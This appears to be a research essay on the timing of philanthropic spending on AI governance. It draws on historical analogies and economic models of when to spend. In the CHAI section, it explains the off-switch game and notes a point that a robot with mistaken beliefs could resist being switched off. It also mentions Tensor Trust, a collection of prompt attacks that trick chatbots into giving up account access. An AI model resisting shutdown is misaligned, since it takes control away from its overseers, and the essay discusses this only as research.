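In the 1970s American conservatives thought that liberals dominated the law schools and much of the legal profession. Donors spent millions of dollars on conservative law firms to bring public-interest cases, as liberal groups did. According to Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), Muehlhauser's main source, the first of these firms did badly. Their founders had organised them by region, which made them dependent on local businessmen, who abandoned their free-market principles whenever state intervention favoured their own companies. The firms also spent most of their effort reacting to liberal causes.

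In 1980 Michael Horowitz described these faults in a report for the Scaife Foundation, one of the movement's donors. He recommended that conservatives specialise by issue, work mainly from Washington, depend less on business and compete for law students. Many foundations agreed, and by the 1990s they had moved their money from the activities he criticised to newer groups. These included the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers and law students, and the Institute for Justice, which opened in 1991 and has since won important Supreme Court cases.

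Most of the organisations did not change course when the donors did. Teles finds that change came from new organisations and that the older ones "only changed much later, if at all", as Hannan and Freeman's theory of inertia would predict. This supports the premise that heavily funded organisations keep their original approach, but not that they leave a field worse off. The older organisations used up money and about ten years, but they do not seem to have stopped the new ones from succeeding.

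AI governance would have had much less time for this kind of correction. If donors had commissioned a critical report on the day of GPT-3's release and then moved as slowly as the conservatives, the new organisations would have opened around 2030, long after ChatGPT came out. The conservatives also knew which way they wanted the courts to move and could tell fairly easily whether their lawyers were winning, while funders of AI governance had no such clear goal and no easy way to judge progress.

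One part of the movement succeeded early. Henry Manne, a law professor, ran seminars that taught economics to judges, and by 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended one. He did not need to predict which cases they would hear, because a judge can apply an understanding of costs and incentives to almost any dispute. A 2017 seminar that taught congressional staff how machine learning works, and why systems fail in unfamiliar conditions, would have been similarly useful whatever kind of AI came next.

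Muehlhauser wanted to spend less than ten hours on this history and treats Teles's account as a reasonable best guess. He adds a caution from the related case of the free-market economists around Friedrich Hayek, who developed their ideas for decades before politicians took them up in the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together. He suspects that they succeeded mainly because their policies benefited large companies and rich people, who paid to promote them, more than because their ideas were ready when a policy window opened. AI safety rules impose costs on some of the richest companies in the world, so similar preparation might achieve less.

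### Cold War experts and Soviet weapons

The nuclear experts who briefed Senators Nunn and Lugar in 1991 had to cope with a sudden change in their subject. Ash Carter, a physicist at Harvard, had worked in the 1980s on superpower rivalry, including missile defence and the control of nuclear forces. The main fear then had been that the Soviet government would order an attack. As the country broke up, the more urgent danger was that a weakened government would lose control of its weapons, more than 600 tonnes of nuclear material, and the million or more people who worked at its nuclear sites.

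Carter and his colleagues wrote a study of this danger that, by Nunn's account, had an "astounding effect" on the senators. Open Philanthropy also cites Carter's recollection that when he briefed Nunn and Lugar, they and their staff were already working on a similar scheme. Carter then helped them draft the bill. Earlier that month, a broader plan to send the Soviet Union $1 billion in aid had failed in Congress, so it probably helped that the new bill was about American security. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

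It's hard to say how much of this was due to the foundations' money. The senators might have passed a bill without Carter, though perhaps a worse one or too late. But experts who had studied how to deter the Soviet Union were now recommending paying to help it, so they had clearly changed their remedy as well as their subject.

Their expertise transferred partly because the weapons had not changed. A warhead that Carter knew about in 1985 had the same locks and much the same guards in 1991, and only the politics around it was new. In AI, the technology itself changed, so a specialist in hiring software had to learn how a different kind of system works before advising on it. A specialist in computer chips was closer to Carter's position. Open Philanthropy uses the story only to show that governing a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk, and does not suggest that the risks from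 AI resemble those from Soviet weapons.

### British plans for an influenza pandemic

Britain spent years preparing for an influenza pandemic, but the next pandemic was Covid-19. After the swine flu of 2009, the Department of Health published an influenza strategy that officials expected they could adapt to other diseases, an idea they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world. In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the official Covid-19 inquiry, Hallett (2024) concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

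The planners had assumed that half the population might fall ill and that 2.5% of those people might die. For Britain's 67 million people in 2020, that meant up to

67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths.

They also assumed that nobody could contain a new virus, so the strategy focused mostly on coping with the sick and the dead. They had not considered how to stop most people from catching the disease, or what that would cost. When Covid arrived, ministers abandoned the strategy and improvised a lockdown. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, told the inquiry that there were no guidelines on when to impose a lockdown and no clear expectations of what it would achieve.

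Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, told the inquiry that preparing for the wrong virus had been a much smaller mistake than preparing to deal with a disaster instead of preventing one. This view was convenient for Hancock, who had inherited the strategy, though Hallett points out that he had been responsible for it since July 2018. If he was right, adding coronaviruses to the strategy would have left its worst fault in place. An AI institute that took up language models but kept its old remedies would have the same problem.

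Better ideas were available inside the same system. A separate programme for rare and dangerous infections routinely tested patients, traced their contacts and isolated them, but nobody had planned to do this on a national scale. Hallett found no good explanation for the difference between the two programmes. Officials had plenty of warning, since SARS, a coronavirus, had spread between countries in 2003. In November 2018, and again a year later, they recorded that the strategy needed a "refresh", meaning only minor changes. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from module 1 of the Covid inquiry*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter recalls that the government's 2017 risk register put the reasonable worst case for a new infectious disease at up to 100 deaths. By the end of 2023, more than 230,000 people in Britain had died with Covid on their death certificates.

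Some scientists did not accept that the focus on influenza was to blame. Thomas House, who had advised the government on modelling, said that the claim "we prepared for flu not COVID" made little sense to him. Coronaviruses differ from one another, and in early 2020 there were serious doubts about whether lockdowns would work. Martin Hibberd, who studies emerging infections, thought that much, but not all, of the planning for influenza would apply to other diseases. These are opinions, some from people who had been involved in the advice, but the record of individual preparations supports Hibberd's view.

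| Prepared for influenza | What happened in 2020 |
| --- | --- |
| National strategy | Ministers abandoned it |
| Stockpile of protective equipment | Hospitals used it, but it contained no gowns |
| Draft pandemic influenza bill | Officials turned it into the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within a week in March |
| Dormant study of pregnant women in hospital with influenza | Researchers switched it to Covid in March and published results in June |

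The pregnancy study was one of several that researchers had designed and got approved in advance, then left dormant until an outbreak. The inquiry wants more of them, which Peter Horby, who directs Oxford's Pandemic Sciences Institute, took as recognition of something that had worked well. The study was easy to switch to a different disease because doctors need to know what happens to pregnant patients in any epidemic. The bill was easy to adapt because it was still a draft, as the EU's AI Act was when ChatGPT appeared. The strategy was harder to reuse because it had already set what the government would and would not try to do.

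Britain's reputation for being well prepared may itself have done harm, because ministers who believe that experts have dealt with a danger have little reason to ask for more work on it. This is the sort of damage the lock-in argument depends on. But Hallett compares Britain's plans with better plans rather than with no plans, and without any preparation for influenza the country might have done worse still. The strategy was also official policy, which the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all adopted, so its faults had more effect than those in a think tank's strategy would.

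Several senior officials concluded that capabilities matter more than plans. Christopher Wormald, the top civil servant at the health department, said it had relied too much on plans and now focused on capabilities that people could combine to suit the disease. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* call for a thorough reassessment of the national strategy at least every three years. An AI institute founded in 2015 with the same rule would have reviewed its work in 2018, probably too early to notice language models, and again in 2021, a year after GPT-3.

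### Technical safety research at MIRI and Berkeley

Technical research on AI safety is the closest comparison, because it had some of the same funders as AI governance, many of the same concerns and the same change in technology to deal with. In the late summer of 2016, Open Philanthropy funded two very different programmes. It gave about $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It also gave $500,000 to MIRI, which worked outside universities on about $2 million a year. This was the largest grant MIRI had received, according to MIRI (2016).

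MIRI's main agenda, which it called agent foundations, was a search for the mathematics of ideal reasoning. One part dealt with guesses about facts that logic has already settled. For example, someone who has not calculated the billionth digit of pi might sensibly give a 10% chance that it is a 7, and MIRI wanted general rules for such guesses. Its researchers hoped that a better theory of reasoning would help people build reliable advanced systems. The theory did not depend on how anyone would build those systems, and it had little to do with neural networks.

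Before making the grant, Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers and eight outside academics to help assess five of MIRI's recent results. It concluded that an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might have produced about as much in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's research agenda was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

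LLMs are a product of deep learning, so four years before GPT-3 the advisers, who included Dario Amodei, later of Anthropic, had identified work that would fit the coming technology badly. Some such judgements can be made without hindsight, and a funder who pays for criticism can avoid funding some of the ideas that will age worst. That weakens the first premise of the lock-in argument, at least for technical work, where the advisers could examine specific results.

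Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI much more money anyway. In October 2017 it recommended $3.75 million over three years. It added a supplement in 2019, when it still saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and recommended another $7.7 million in 2020, the year of GPT-3. It had valued MIRI from the start for other things, such as its early account of the alignment problem, its unusual point of view and the researchers it had inspired. Those are good reasons to support an institute whose agenda may be wrong, but they also show how a funder can know that work fits badly and still pay for more of it.

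MIRI changed its agenda over time. It began some work on machine learning in 2016, but this lapsed within about a year as the researchers leading it left. In December 2020 its leaders announced that its main research since 2017 had largely failed. In March 2023 its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. The following year MIRI put public communication and policy ahead of research, and the people still working on agent foundations left to continue that work elsewhere. The terms MIRI had popularised stayed in use after much of the research behind them had ended.

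MIRI's leaders changed their methods completely but still believed that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. People who share this view will think MIRI dropped a failed approach, while critics will think its leaders attached a new remedy to an old framing and gave up on technical solutions just as researchers gained powerful systems to experiment on. Both can agree that more researchers in 2016 would have meant more work that MIRI later abandoned. Results like these may partly explain why Berger found the returns on early technical grants disappointing.

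CHAI started from a different idea, that a machine should be unsure what people want and should learn it from them. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley showed why such a machine might let people switch it off. Suppose a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a person, who knows the value of *U* when the robot does not. If the robot simply acts, it can expect the average value of *U*. If it lets the person decide, the person will stop it whenever *U* is negative, so it can expect the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never lower. For example, if there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 units and a 40% chance that it costs 10, acting at once is worth

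0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units,

and waiting for the person's decision is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 units.

The advantage disappears if the robot is certain that the action is good. It also depends on the person judging correctly and the robot having sensible beliefs about what the person might want. In 2017 Ryan Carey, then at MIRI, pointed out that a robot with mistaken beliefs could still resist people who tried to switch it off.

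Like agent foundations, this argument does not depend on how anyone builds the machine. But it rests on the problem of inferring what people want from their behavior, which became a practical problem for language models. Companies train chatbots partly by asking people which of two answers is better and fitting a scoring program to the replies. Researchers who had studied why people's choices are an imperfect guide to their wishes could offer useful advice on this method. CHAI's researchers could also warn that companies often treat the resulting score as what people want, while CHAI's theory calls for the system to stay uncertain about what they want.

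After 2020 Open Philanthropy gave CHAI about another $11 million, and young people did much of the adapting. Rohin Shah finished a doctorate there in 2020 and joined DeepMind's safety team. Adam Gleave finished his in 2022 and helped to found FAR AI, a research non-profit. In 2023 Sam Toyer, other students and Russell published Tensor Trust, a collection of more than 126,000 attacks on language models. The attacks came from an online game in which players tried to trick one another's chatbots into giving up access to an account. Nobody could have planned that project in 2016. Russell kept arguing for machines that are uncertain about human wishes. He also signed the 2023 letter that called for a pause and testified in the Senate.

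A university centre can usually drop outdated ideas more easily than a policy institute, because its doctoral students leave after about five years and their replacements want to work on whatever is new. They can also test an idea on a language model within weeks, while a policy analyst may wait years to learn whether a recommendation was any good. Outdated ideas could therefore survive longer in AI governance than they did at CHAI.

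### What carried over and what stuck

People mostly reused preparations that did not depend on the danger taking one particular form. These included the dormant pregnancy study, Carter's knowledge of warheads, the economics that judges learned from Manne and the polio charity's network of volunteers. New people also helped. Secular philosophers changed bioethics, new organisations changed conservative law and students changed CHAI, each more than the founders did.

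Criticism led to adaptation only when someone with money or authority acted on it. Horowitz's report led to changes because the donors who read it could move their grants. British officials twice wrote that their strategy needed revising, but nothing obliged anyone to revise it.

Early ideas lasted longest when they became part of a law, court ruling, textbook or government strategy that other people had to follow or learn. A lack of competing ideas entrenched them further. American doctors had left medical ethics to others, and Britain had only one pandemic strategy. A philanthropist with $100 million for AI governance in 2016 could have reduced the risk of locking in early ideas by funding several centres that disagreed with one another, even if some of their work overlapped, and by delaying campaigns for detailed laws.

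These cases are a poor guide to how often early specialists adapt, because people remember them for their dramatic outcomes. Muehlhauser chose his partly by whether good sources existed, and people usually write a field's history only if it succeeded or failed spectacularly. That leaves out what may be the most common outcome, in which a foundation supports 20 people for ten years and very little happens. Nearly all of these fields also eventually became important, which a funder in 2016 could not have counted on for AI. A fairer test would start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every field that the Ford Foundation supported in 1970, and follow each one for 30 years.

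## Calculating when to spend

Without a list like that, funders have to guess how often early specialists adapt. Several researchers have put such guesses into explicit arguments and equations. These show how likely adaptation had to be for early spending to beat saving, and which other guesses change the answer, though they can't show what a bigger field would have done when language models arrived.

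### Which work to do early

Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked when work against threats to humanity's survival does the most good. The main reason to wait, which Ord calls nearsightedness, is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may discover that another kind matters more, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. In governance, this concern applies most to detailed work on one application, such as a bill on loan-scoring software or a campaign against one class of weapon.

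Three other considerations favour an early start. The first is course setting, which means working out whether a field is heading the right way. The sooner a field corrects a mistake, the less effort it wastes, so Flynn's disentanglement research belongs at the beginning. The second is self-improvement, which covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a degree or political influence. A fellowship that teaches engineers how Congress works would count, as would anything that makes an institute less likely to collapse. The third is growth, which means using work or money now to have more of it later. A donor can invest, and a field can recruit people who recruit others. Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could well lead to a hundred hours of later work.

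Ord was less sure about serial depth, which means that some jobs have stages that must be done one after another. No budget in 2023 could have produced an analyst with seven years' experience by the end of that year. But the business examples Ord knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

Ord guessed that specialised research might be worth less than a tenth as much if done early rather than late, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much if done early. If both guesses were right, two grants made on the same day could differ in value a hundredfold. A donor in 2016 would then have had to choose the kind of work before deciding how much to spend. Ord was relying on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. That left more time for investments and movements to grow than there turned out to be before the surge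 of 2023. At 3% a year, money grows by only 30% in nine years.

Ord thinks political influence and committed supporters are less subject to nearsightedness because people can apply them to whatever turns out to matter. People who hold the capacity view say much the same. But Ord also warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its core values or fall apart. Recruiting many weapons lawyers in 2017 could have counted as growth while still tying the field to weapons.

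Early readers of the essay thought it undervalued direct work. One argued that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while endless talk about it attracts people who like to talk, and that trying something concrete teaches lessons that theory cannot. Ord had already allowed for some early research on similar grounds. In January 2026, a forum editor revived the essay and asked whether people should have put more into building the community over the past decade. The few who replied mostly agreed, though one was hesitant because the decade had also been quite successful.

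### The case for some early direct work

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt added that uncertainty about when specialised work will be needed is a reason to do it early. If the danger comes soon, only the few people already at work can help, so each of them matters more. Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the effort spent on it, so going from $1 million to $2 million helps as much as going from $10 million to $20 million.

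Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied rough estimates. By the median estimates, AI at roughly human level was 0.22 times as likely to arrive within 20 years as in the 50 years after that. Present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and the later case would receive ten times as much effort in all. The value of extra work on the early case, compared with the later one, was therefore

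0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3.

In a second version, work done now also attracts more work later. The ratio then falls to 0.22 × 3 ≈ 0.7, which slightly favours the later case. Cotton-Barratt noted that the individual estimates varied enough to reverse the result. In a later postscript, Ord accepted that the effect could be large.

The same reasoning applies to policy windows. If one had opened in 2018, donors who were saving for 2028 would have missed it, and the handful of people with proposals would have had unusual influence. This favours funding a few concrete proposals early, even if most become outdated.

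Ord returned to the subject in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He recalls that the phrase "AI governance" meant nothing to him when he first met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, whereas the field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their advice. Ord uses the field as an example of work that needs years to pay off, and advises people who plan for a distant date to avoid approaches tailored to the details of today's world. Unlike a campaign against one product, a broad institute founded in 2016 would have been long-term work that didn't depend on the details of the world at that time.

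### The Cook and Corlouer model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), published five weeks before ChatGPT's release, expresses the question as a set of equations. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches people at most mental work. The model has one funder, who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and decides each year how much to spend on research and how much on influence. Research includes technical knowledge and skilled people. Influence is the degree of control over how AI develops, through personal contacts or laws. Unspent money earns a return.

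Let *R* and *I* be the existing amounts of research and influence, and *x* and *y* the millions of dollars spent on each in a year. With the default numbers,

yearly change in *R* = *x*⁰·³ − 0.03*R*,

yearly change in *I* = *c* × *y*⁰·² × *I*⁰·³ − 0.25*I*.

Because the exponents are small, returns diminish steeply. Ten times as much money in a year produces only about twice as much new research (10⁰·³ ≈ 2.0) and 1.6 times as much new influence. The term *I*⁰·³ makes influence cheaper for a funder who already has some. The number *c*, which stands for competition, falls from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 by 2022, because more groups are trying to influence AI and there are more companies to influence. The last term in each line is the value that research and influence lose every year.

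Research and influence together determine the chance that AGI goes well. That chance follows an S-shaped curve, so the first efforts achieve little, the next ones a lot and the last ones little again. The program then searches for the spending plan with the best overall chance of success, given the user's beliefs about when AGI will arrive. Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders, who were spending at most 3% of their capital a year, should spend at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%. The table gives rough averages for 2022 to 2030.

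| Median date for AGI | Making AGI safe is easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

If the problem is hard and AGI is far off, the funder does better to save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. The gain from getting the schedule right is fairly modest, since in most cases the best plan did 5% to 15% better than simply spending the investment returns.

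The model has about 40 inputs, most of them guesses, and Cook and Corlouer thought its biggest weakness was that it handled research by outsiders poorly. More than half of the wealth behind their estimate of available money belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed the following month. Cook later acknowledged that the inputs needed updating to reflect lower funding and shorter timelines.

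The model also had an error in its optional "fire alarm", a last period in which funders know that AGI is close and can spend much of what they have left. The economist Phil Trammell pointed out that the value of waiting for the alarm depended on the unit of money. With the default powers of 0.2 before the alarm and 0.1 during it, $100 million spent on influence during the alarm achieves 100⁰·¹ ÷ 100⁰·² ≈ 63% as much as the same sum spent earlier if money is measured in millions, but about 16% if it is measured in single dollars. The error doesn't affect the main results, which assume that there is no alarm, but Cook has not recomputed the results that include one. Those results matter here because 2023 was something like a fire alarm for governance.

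Other assumptions give funders a reason to save. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a toy model in which money left over once AGI exists still has value. Cook has come to think that money will most likely be useless by then, so donors should give more aggressively. Cook's follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (2022), estimates that a funder who switched from near-certainty that AGI was coming around 2039 to near-certainty that it was coming around 2027, and changed the spending plan to match, would improve the result by 40%. Cook was less confident in this figure than in the earlier ones, but it suggests that being wrong about the date can do as much harm as spending too slowly.

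### Lock-in as faster loss of value

At the default rates, influence loses half its value in 2.8 years and research in about 23. Seven years after a one-off grant, about 17% of the influence and 81% of the research remain. This conflicts with Ord's view that political influence was among the resources most worth building early. Ord was thinking of influence that needs little upkeep, while Cook and Corlouer expected the companies that funders had cultivated to become less important. Officials also leave their posts, so a think tank has to keep making new contacts.

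Early spending on influence does poorly on these numbers. A given sum spent in 2015 would have bought 1 unit of influence, of which 0.17 would have remained in 2022, while the same sum spent in 2022 would have bought 0.6. This calculation leaves out that existing influence makes it easier to gain more, and an institute with a steady income can replace what it loses. The calculation suggests that early grants for influence make sense mainly if someone is willing to keep paying.

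The rates for research already include some loss from changes in technology. Cook and Corlouer guessed that if AGI did not come until 2050, between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful by then. That means losing 4% to 16% a year over 28 years. They settled on 3% for research of all kinds, with a plausible range of 1% to 20%. At 20%, a quarter of the research from 2016 would still have been useful in 2023.

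Someone who fears lock-in can therefore account for part of that risk by choosing a higher rate. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that an institute's work becomes worthless within seven years because its staff keep focusing on narrow AI. On average, that is equivalent to losing about 6% of the work's value a year, on top of ordinary ageing. Modelling the loss as sudden would be more accurate, because expertise in regulating single-purpose software kept most of its value until chatbots became the main concern.

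The model doesn't capture two parts of the worry. First, its rate of loss is the same for a small field and a large one, but on Arthur's account of increasing returns, a large field can stay stuck after a shock that frees a small one. Second, research or influence in the model can shrink towards zero but never below it, so extra money may be wasted but can't do the damage that the lock-in argument depends on.

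### A break-even calculation

A simpler calculation can include damage. Suppose a donor in the 2010s has a sum to spend on governance and can either spend it at once or save it for *t* years at a growth rate of *r*. Let *a* be the chance that the early capacity adapts to new technology, *V* its value if it does, and *H* the harm if it does not. Let *L* be the value of what the original sum would buy if the donor spent it late. Early spending is worth *aV* − (1 − *a*)*H* on average, and late spending is worth (1 + *r*)ᵗ*L*. Early spending therefore wins when

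*a* > ((1 + *r*)ᵗ*L* + *H*) / (*V* + *H*).

Purely for illustration, let *V* be 10 units, *H* 2 and *L* 6. These values assume that experienced people are worth more than newcomers and that a stuck institute is a slight hindrance. Without growth, the threshold is (6 + 2)/(10 + 2), or 67%. With 5% annual growth for five years, late spending is worth 7.7 units and the threshold rises to 80%.

| Illustrative case | *H* | *L* | Growth of savings | Chance of adapting needed |
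| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 2 | 6 | None | 67% |
| Savings grow | 2 | 6 | 5% for five years | 80% |
| Savings grow, but late capacity is worth little | 2 | 3 | 5% for five years | 49% |
| Savings lose half their value | 2 | 6 | −50% in all | 42% |
| Stuck institutes do no harm | 0 | 6 | None | 60% |
| Stuck institutes do great harm | 10 | 6 | None | 80% |

Halving the value of late capacity, *L*, lowers the threshold from 80% to 49%, so two people who agree about how often institutes adapt can still disagree about early funding. *we need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 appeal for faster giving, argues that a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 cannot, because the politics of one election shape the next. That would make *L* small. But the Center for AI Safety opened in 2022 and was prominent a year later, so late money had some value.

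Harm has little effect on the threshold unless it is large. Increasing it from zero to 2 units raises the threshold by seven percentage points. Muehlhauser's arithmetic on sign uncertainty has the same structure as this calculation. The evidence from the five early organisations followed above isn't enough to show whether *a* was nearer 50% or 80%.

Growth is uncertain too. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several big donors' fortunes depend heavily on AI companies. A commenter on Chen's questions reported an estimate from the AI model Claude of a 10% chance that those companies would lose roughly 80% of their value within two years. The commenter would have guessed higher. Donors' savings can therefore shrink just when AI disappoints, though money for AI safety might also be less useful then.

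### What the calculation leaves out

In the formula, doubling savings makes them twice as useful, whatever other donors do. The philosopher Will MacAskill has argued for saving until an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss returns of 10 to 100 times. Tenfold growth would turn an *L* of 6 into 60, and no chance of adapting, however high, would then justify early spending worth 10 units.

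Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, replies that other future donors hold the same stocks. A donor whose $1 billion is half of this year's giving could wait until it becomes $10 billion, but by then others might be giving $1 trillion a year. If influence depends on a donor's share of the total, growth common to all donors cancels out, and in the starting case the threshold returns to 67%. The threshold falls further if rivals' money arrives in the meantime. MacAskill also worries that large-scale giving may require lessons from experience that AI labour cannot speed up.

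Diminishing returns count against very heavy funding more than against a moderate increase. If new research grows as spending to the power of 0.3, an extra dollar at ten times the actual spending achieves only a fifth as much as before (10⁻⁰·⁷ ≈ 0.2). An early dollar that was worth 10 units would then be worth 2, less than a late dollar worth 6, even if the early work were certain to be adapted. With an exponent of 0.6, the top of the range that Cook and Corlouer thought plausible, the early dollar would be worth 4. But late dollars also achieve less when many donors arrive at once, as they might after an event like ChatGPT. Returns in the model diminish within each year, so a donor who expanded steadily from 2016 would have lost less than one who spent the same sum in a rush.

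Funders can also raise *a* through the terms of their grants. Suppose a seven-year grant starts in 2016 and the funder can stop it at the end of 2020, after GPT-3's release. If the institute looks stuck, the funder avoids the harm and still has two-sevenths of the money, which would buy late capacity worth 1.7 units. The threshold falls from 67% to (6 − 1.7)/(10 − 1.7), or about 52%. However, if the threat of cancellation deters good recruits and lowers *V* from 10 to 8, the threshold rises to 68%, which cancels the gain. A secure grant with a broad remit avoids this problem.

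Computing power is more flexible than any institute because it can be switched to a new method overnight and has no reputation to protect. That makes it a best case for committing early. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that commits a fixed share of its computers to safety research before anyone knows which methods will work. The early commitment has little downside unless safety work also advances AI's abilities. This exception resembles the complaint that people who worried early about AI inspired the companies they now fear.

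Early mistakes can also teach a funder how to spend the rest of its money. Carol N thinks that giving now provides information and practice, and that organisations need calendar time to win trust and find out what works. In the starting case, spending the whole budget late is worth 6 units. Suppose the donor instead spends a tenth of it early on projects that all fail, but learns enough to make the remaining nine-tenths a sixth more effective. The total is then 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 units, slightly more than from waiting. A small early programme can therefore pay for itself even if every institute it funds gets stuck, provided somebody studies the failures before the next round of grants.
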